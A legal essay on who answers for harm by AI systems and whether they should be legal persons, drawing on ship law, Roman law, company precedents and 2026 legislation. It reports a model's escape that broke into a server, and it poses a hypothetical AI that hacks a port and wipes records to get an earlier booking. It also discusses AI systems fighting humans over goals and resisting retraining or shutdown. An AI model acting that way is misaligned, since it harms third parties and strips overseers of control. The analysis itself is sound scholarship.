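The main American statute on computer crime generally requires intentional access without permission. If an employee breaks into another company's network on the job, a prosecutor might attribute the employee's state of mind to the company, but a model is not an employee. Jon Polenberg argues that in a model's escape in July, the necessary state of mind "belongs to no one" (article abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Polenberg on Artificial Intelligence and Legal Attribution*, 2026). Schneier similarly observes that nobody at OpenAI explicitly chose to break into a server.

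That is a gap in criminal law, but a smaller one in civil law. A company that sues for negligence does not have to show that anyone meant to break in. It can base its claim on people's failure to control the experiment, although it would also have to prove that they owed it a duty of care and that it suffered a loss.

European regulators also deal with the developer rather than the model. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, so a developer might argue that it does not cover an experiment of this kind.

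Calling a model misaligned does not relieve its developer of responsibility. Similarly, a shipowner who explains a collision by saying the captain was reckless gives the victim a reason to question the owner's choice of captain.

### Could a court arrest an AI system?

Suppose a small haulage firm uses an AI system to book deliveries. To get an earlier slot at a port, the system breaks into the port's computers and wipes the booking records, which costs the port $2 million. The firm has no insurance and almost no money. The port asks a court to seize the AI system and sell it, as if it were a ship.

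The firm runs a freely downloadable model on a rented server. A court officer could look for these things:

| What the officer finds | Who owns it | What it would fetch |
|---|---|---|
| The server | A cloud-computing company | $200,000 |
| The copy of the model | The firm, under a free licence | $0 |
| The system's instructions and stored records | The firm | $15,000 |
| An account from which the system pays for bookings | The firm | $45,000 |

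The firm's own property would bring in $60,000, or 3% of the port's loss. Adding the server would raise this to 13%, but the cloud company would then lose its machine because of what a customer's software did, much as Tina Bennis lost her share of a car. The copy of the model, the closest equivalent to the offending ship, would sell for nothing because anyone can download another.

If the firm had instead been using a developer's secret model over the internet, it would have no copy to seize. The developer's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, might be worth billions to a competitor, but largely because they are secret. Selling a copy to pay a $2 million debt could destroy far more value than that, and would give the highest bidder a system that had just broken into a port. The developer would almost certainly pay the $2 million first, so the threat of seizure would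 make it pay even if the firm's careless instructions had caused all the harm.

Seizure also would not reliably stop the harm. The *Malek Adhel* could not attack anyone once the navy had it, but the haulage firm could download the same model again within the hour, and thousands of other copies would go on behaving the same way. To stop them, a court would have to order people not to run the model or order the developer to correct it, and those are orders *in personam*.

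Seizure makes more sense for a system whose owner nobody can find. If the system pays for its own computing from a cryptocurrency account, taking the money compensates the victims and may shut the system down. American prosecutors already bring forfeiture cases against cryptocurrency, although to take it they need the keys to the account or the help of an exchange that holds it.

The most useful part of the ship model may be the bond that owners post to get a ship released. A legislature could require anyone who gives an AI system access to outside computers to post a bond in advance. With a $1 million bond, the port would recover half its loss without having to prove who was at fault for the break-in, and the amount it recovered would no longer depend on the value of the AI model.

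### The Roman peculium

Roman law similarly provided a fund to back the contracts of someone who could not own property. A master could let an enslaved person manage a *peculium*, which might be money, a shop or other slaves, but which legally belonged to the master. If the enslaved person failed to pay under a contract, the creditor could normally recover from the master only up to the value of the peculium, plus anything the master had gained from the deal. The master could first deduct from the peculium whatever the enslaved person owed him.

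The Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital version for robots and AI systems. Suppose the haulage firm gives its system a fund of $45,000, of which $5,000 is a loan from the firm. The system orders $120,000 of fuel and cannot pay, and the firm has used $10,000 of the fuel in its own lorries. Under the Roman rules, the supplier would recover $40,000 from the fund and $10,000 for the firm's gain, and lose the other $70,000. The firm would know its maximum loss in advance, and a careful supplier could check the balance before delivering.

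But Roman law made a master liable for the full amount if he had ordered the transaction, or if he had put an enslaved person in charge of a shop or a ship and the transaction fell within that appointment. A firm that makes an AI system its purchasing manager looks much more like a master who made such an appointment, so a Roman judge might well have made it pay the whole $120,000.

The peculium also worked partly because the enslaved people who managed it had reasons to look after it. Many hoped to buy their freedom with what they saved. An AI system may have no comparable reason to protect its fund, and nobody should want to create one by reproducing the conditions of slavery.

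The limit applied mainly to contracts. For theft or damage, noxal surrender would let the haulage firm hand over its copy of a free model instead of paying damages, which would cost it nothing. The fuel supplier can refuse to deal with a system that has only $45,000 behind it, but the port never agreed to deal with the system.

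## Legal personhood for AI

Under Roman law, a master owned the fund, or peculium, that an enslaved person managed. Some lawyers would go further and let an AI system own its fund, make contracts in its own name and sue anyone who cheated it. The system would then be a legal person, at least for those purposes.

### One status or several

On Kurki's bundle theory, legal personhood is made up of separate parts, and a legislature could grant an AI system some of them without the others. Public arguments about AI personhood often assume instead that a legislature must either treat a system as property or give it everything a human has. The passive parts of the bundle, such as owning property and being protected from violence, require nothing of their holder, so even a baby has them. The active parts, such as making contracts and answering for crimes, depend on what the holder does.

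Kurki also separates three reasons for giving an AI system a legal position: it might matter for its own sake, someone might have to answer for the harm it does, or it might be useful in business. Each reason supports different parts of the bundle. A system that trades well might need a bank account, but its skill at trading doesn't justify forbidding its owner to delete it.

The precedents fit the bundle theory much better than the idea that personhood is a single status, because ships, companies and the Whanganui River each have some of a person's legal abilities and lack others.

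The idea of a single status partly fits human beings, who do not have to win each basic right separately. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) therefore distinguishes two routes to personhood. An AI system could in theory become a natural person because of what it is, or an artificial person because that would be useful. The paper traces this distinction to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in 1250 that a monastery could hold rights, but not the same kind as a human being, because it had no soul. Companies and temple idols are precedents only for artificial personhood, while the Argentine case of Cecilia the chimpanzee is closer to natural personhood.

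### Three arguments from the older cases

Law develops by analogy, so Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of AI personhood eventually, and thinks lawyers could build a plausible argument for it on the rights of companies. A simple version runs:

1. A company is a legal person, although it has no body or mind of its own.
2. So a legal person needs neither.
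3. AI systems can negotiate, pay bills and keep records, which a company has traditionally done only through people.
4. So the law can treat AI systems as legal persons too.

A legislature has the power to make an AI system a legal person, but the comparison with companies gives no reason to do so. Companies let people pool their money and trade under one name, and an AI system can already help with that, without being a legal person, by working for a company that people own. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, 2024) accepts companies as the best comparison but counts it against AI personhood, arguing that corporate rights have mainly helped capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. That is a sweeping verdict on company law, but anyone who relies on the precedent should weigh its harms as well as its benefits.

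The argument from ships is more modest. Courts hold ships liable although ships have no rights, so liability does not require rights. AI systems, like ships, do harm for which the responsible human may be hard to find or unable to pay. The law could therefore make an AI system liable without giving it rights.

The first premise is sound, but unlike a ship, a copy of a free model has no resale value, so seizing it would not compensate a victim. The law would have to attach a fund or an insurance policy to the AI system. The fund or insurer would then pay the victim, and calling the system liable would add very little.

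Deities and rivers provide an argument for rights:

1. Indian idols and the Whanganui River hold rights, although they cannot speak or act.
2. Humans whom the law recognises as their representatives make their claims for them.
3. A legislature could appoint a similar guardian for an AI system.
4. So an AI system could hold rights even if it could not conduct a lawsuit.

A guardian needs some standard for deciding what to ask for. An idol's shebait can follow the donor's purpose, and a river's guardians can measure pollution. What an AI system appears to want, however, depends on how its developer trained it. The developer also knows the most about the system but would have the worst conflict of interest as its guardian. An AI system may not need a guardian, though, because it can tell a lawyer what it wants. It would then resemble an adult client more than an idol, provided the instructions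 were really its own.

*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, observes that arguments for it "ride effortlessly" on earlier arguments for the personhood of companies, animals and trees. This is a reason for caution, because an argument that works equally well for a tree and a chatbot probably depends on few facts about either.

### The case for a few rights

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could be a legal person. He imagined an AI that first advises the human trustee of a fund, then makes nearly all the decisions, and finally replaces the trustee. One objection is that nobody could make an AI trustee pay for its mistakes. Solum answered that it could carry insurance. Another objection is that it could not use judgment in a situation its makers had not foreseen. This was a strong objection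 in 1992 but is much weaker now.

Solum was more cautious about constitutional rights. He thought we would have good reason to treat AI systems as persons if they behaved the right way in daily life and cognitive science found that the processes behind this behaviour were fairly similar to those in human minds. The trustee does not need to pass this test, which fits the bundle theory well.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems a few rights because doing so would protect humans. They worry about systems that have their own goals and enough power to fight over them. They argue that under present law, such systems and humans would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other even though both would be better off at peace.

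To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side. A side that attacks alone gets 5 and its victim gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

Salib and Goldstein propose using trade to make peace more valuable to each side. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs done to them, as companies can. An AI system has little reason to work for a payment that anyone may take back, but it has a reason if a court will enforce the bargain. If repeated trade raises each side's payoff for keeping the peace from 3 to 7, both do better than the 5 they would get by breaking it.

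But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since its payoff is then 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace a stable outcome, but mutual attack remains stable too. For peace to be stable in this example, trade must also add more than 2 to each side's payoff, which it might not do if AI systems could do everything that humans could sell them. Property could even work against the plan, because a rich AI system would have more resources to fight with. The argument is strongest for a period when AI systems are powerful enough to be dangerous but still need people.

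### The case against

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, For, and By the People*, accept that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, but they think doing so would be morally unnecessary and would cause legal trouble. A manufacturer could direct victims' claims to a robot that owned nothing, and a robot that violated someone's rights might have nothing a court could usefully take away.

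One warning about legal personhood for AI comes from the International Tin Council, an organisation that governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing its creditors hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the creditors could not make the member states pay, because the Council was a separate legal person. If an AI system were a legal person and went bankrupt, courts might likewise refuse to make the people behind it pay its customers.

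Hoel and Aguirre consider both routes to personhood and argue that natural personhood depends on there being a single conscious subject that lasts over time and can feel pleasure and pain. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. Even a conscious system, they say, would lack the lasting, unified self that the law protects in a human if it ran as something like a swarm.

One objection to granting AI systems limited legal rights is that small grants would lead to larger ones. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, points out that an AI system, unlike a company, can argue for its own rights, and that companies have already gained many rights, including the right to spend money on elections. In his view, an AI system that runs a company "inherits all those rights too".

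Hoel's claim overstates the law. A managing director decides how a company uses its rights, but the company keeps those rights when the director leaves. The same would be true of an AI agent that its owner replaced. Hoel is right about influence, though, because whoever decides where a company's money goes has the practical benefit of its right to spend, regardless of what is recorded in the register.

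The history of companies gives the slippery-slope argument mixed support. The reporter's headnote in *Santa Clara* shows how a right can become established without anyone arguing for it. But the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let an association sue as a pauper and denied AT&T "personal privacy", so judges have been able to grant organizations some rights without granting them all.

Schneier is mainly concerned about free speech. He argues that the First Amendment rests on the assumption that others can persuade, shame or jail a speaker, and that speech takes some effort. An AI system can produce millions of individually tailored political messages in an hour. He writes that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, told a federal court in Colorado that Grok's outputs were protected speech. The previous year, after Grok praised Hitler, the company had blamed a code update, and the apology had appeared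 under Grok's name.

Personhood would make that kind of apology more useful to a company by giving it another legal person to blame. Schneier's test for a speaker would also exclude companies, since nobody can jail a company either, yet American courts protect what companies say. He could answer that a company's words come from people who can go to jail. That answer works for an ordinary press release, and it would deny protection to text that no person wrote, read or chose, as he wants.

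*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) responds to the worry that rights would make it illegal to turn off a dangerous AI system. It argues that American law would permit a compulsory off-switch even for a system that was a natural person with a right to go on existing. Courts already balance one person's rights against other people's safety. The paper distinguishes permanent deletion, which would be hard to justify, from a suspension that saves the system's weights and current state so that someone can restart it later. A suspended system would get regular safety reviews.

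This deals with most of the legal difficulty. Police can arrest a suspect before any trial, and an engineer could likewise suspend a system and let it contest the suspension afterwards. But the proposal concerns switching systems off, while developers correct a faulty system mostly by retraining it. A person with a right to continued existence might object much more plausibly to retraining than to a pause.

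### Many entities, one model

A legislature might try to meet Bryson and her colleagues' objection by requiring every AI entity to hold enough money to pay its victims. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains why this may fail. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks whether the people who benefit would still take enough care.

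His first difficulty is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose the law requires $100,000 of capital for each AI system, and a delivery firm runs fifty. If one company holds all fifty, it must have $5 million, and someone who suffers $2 million of damage can recover all of it. If the firm puts each system in its own entity, the total is still $5 million, but the victim can reach only the $100,000 in one entity. The taxi owner in *Walkovszky* did much the same with ten companies, although he had to buy cabs.

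The second difficulty is that many entities run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail together. If 1,000 entities each have a 1% chance per year of causing $2 million of harm, and they fail independently, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $20 million, and will seldom see twice as many. If they all fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $2 billion in the other. The average annual loss is the same, but only independent failures are easy to insure.

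Only the model's developer can fix a shared defect, but Zucca finds that the developer bears a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules. He compares this with securitisation, in which a lender makes loans and sells them to investors. Financial regulators make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk so that it has some reason to lend carefully. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would need to keep nearly all of the loss that the entities using its model could not pay. If nobody could observe how much safety work the developer had done, it would have to bear the full harm from its model's defects.

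Ordinary capital rules would not achieve this. Insurance regulation often requires enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, or all but the worst one in 200. Suppose the shared $2 billion failure has a 1-in-250 chance each year. Because that is less likely than 1 in 200, the rule requires no capital for it. Better safety work that cut the chance to 1 in 1,000 would prevent an average of $6 million of harm a year but would not change the developer's capital requirement.

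Zucca's remedy is to add up liability across all entities one owner controls, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. This would be hard to apply to developers who give a model away, since they earn nothing from the thousands of firms that use it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to exempt free models, as the EU's product liability rules partly do. An exemption would leave people harmed by defects in those models with only thinly funded entities to sue.

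### Which copy is the person?

Earlier non-humans, such as the ship *Malek Adhel* and the elephant Happy, were easy to count because there was only one of each. An AI system can run as thousands of instances at once, and its owner can copy, alter or delete any of them.

Suppose an AI bookkeeping system rents a server in its own name for a year at $2,000 a month. In March, its owner copies it. Both copies have a record of signing the contract, and the server provider wants the April rent. No one can determine who owes it until the law defines what the renter was.

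If an AI system could sign a contract as a legal person, a court would need to identify which entity was the party to it. It might be the model's weights, but the same weights may be doing the accounts of 10,000 other customers, and any debt under the contract would then belong to the model they all use. It might be the running instance, but that perhaps lasted four minutes and ended when the contract was signed. The most workable candidate is a particular deployment with its own memory, instructions and bank account, although it would have two successors if the owner copied it.

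A public register could settle who is liable when an AI runs as several copies. It would list one entity with one account, and that entity would owe the rent, for example, whichever copy kept the books. This works because the registered entity is the legal person and the software only acts for it, which makes the arrangement very close to an ordinary company. Hoel and Aguirre also want AI systems registered, though under human control.

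Registration is not enough for rights that protect an AI system for its own sake. If the system could suffer, the suffering would happen somewhere in the running software, and a register entry would not show whether 1,000 instances were one sufferer or 1,000. Political rights would pose a worse problem because, as Hoel observes, AI systems with the vote could copy themselves and soon outnumber human voters.

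An owner's ability to alter an AI system also threatens the property rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend. If a system earned $50,000, its owner could retrain it to give the owner the money, and the gift would formally be voluntary. A court could protect the system's property only by restricting how the owner may change it, and those restrictions might also stop the owner from correcting dangerous behaviour.

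The same problem affects testimony. PETA could attribute a wish for royalties to a macaque because the macaque could not contradict it. An AI system can say what it wants, but its developer can train it to ask for freedom or to insist that it has no wishes, and it may say either with equal fluency. American federal courts make witnesses promise to tell the truth in a form meant to impress that duty on their conscience. The courts also rely on cross-examination and the threat of prosecution for perjury, but that threat has little force against an AI system that its owner can rewrite overnight.

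Because an AI system can be copied, a court could put the same question to 1,000 instances in different words and compare the answers. Disagreement would be a good reason to distrust them, but thorough training would also produce consistent answers, so a judge would need other evidence. This could include training records, independent experts' examination of the system's internal workings, or choices the system had made when nothing seemed to depend on them. In the cases about books attributed to spirits, judges did not let a writer's sincere account of her own authorship settle the matter, and they would have more reason to be careful with an AI system's account of itself.

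### What legislatures have done

In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. It also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission never proposed the idea. In October 2020 the Parliament itself recommended that new liability rules start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since chosen to make manufacturers liable for defective software.

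Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah passed a law that forbids government bodies from recognising personhood in AI, plants, animals, land or bodies of water. The scope of the Idaho and Utah laws suggests that legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for nature as for AI. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with explicit bans as of 2026.

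These bans may have less effect than their supporters hope. An AI agent that runs a Delaware company does not need to be a legal person, because the company already is one. Idaho's wording also leaves it unclear whether a law that let an AI system hold a single bank account would grant personhood. A broader Ohio bill, introduced in 2025, would address the company route by barring AI systems from serving as directors or managers. It would also bar them from owning property or marrying.

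Kentucky may be the next state to rule out legal personhood for AI. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, was introducing a bill to bar people from treating AI as a person or using it to avoid criminal liability. The liability provision would probably matter more in court, since no American court has accepted an AI system as a person, but defendants have many reasons to blame one.

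In May 2026, Argentina's President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), he described its main novelty in the Financial Times as a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would operate and which could exist without human shareholders. Milei argued that limited liability was a precondition for such businesses, and compared it with the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. The company's owners would still have to disclose who ultimately benefited.

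He also cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in which a federal court in California found that an organisation governed through blockchain software could be a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for their firm's debts, so people who run a business through software without forming a company may have to pay its debts themselves.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in June against Argentina's plan for AI-run companies and got into a public argument with President Javier Milei, according to *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (Gestión, 2026). The bill was less radical than their argument suggested, because it required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) found in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. Giving the promoter unlimited liability is odd if limited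 liability is a precondition for these companies.

The government retreated further in August. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced changes to guarantee that a human or legal person would be responsible for every automated company. That rules out a company for which nobody is responsible, but the "legal person" could be another company, which might have no money. Delaware's draft has the same weakness. The Argentine bill had not become law by 27 September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quoted experts who called it a leap into the void.

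### Protection without personhood

A developer can protect an AI system without legal personhood or new legislation. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models from 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the company is highly uncertain whether the models have moral status. The rule covers only extreme cases, and users may still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research.

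By Christopher Stone's standards, Anthropic's ban on abusing Claude gives Claude no rights of its own. Nobody can sue in Claude's name, and no court would award Claude anything. Anthropic can enforce the rule against a customer, ignore a violation or drop the rule. Claude has less legal protection than a dog in New York, where cruelty to animals is a crime. If the models feel nothing, the ban does little harm, because it only stops a few customers from abusing them.

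Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control. This objection applies more strongly to training a model to defend its own interests, which may well make it resist correction, than to a rule about what customers may type. Such a rule need not be part of training, although a model could still learn about it from news reports in its training data.
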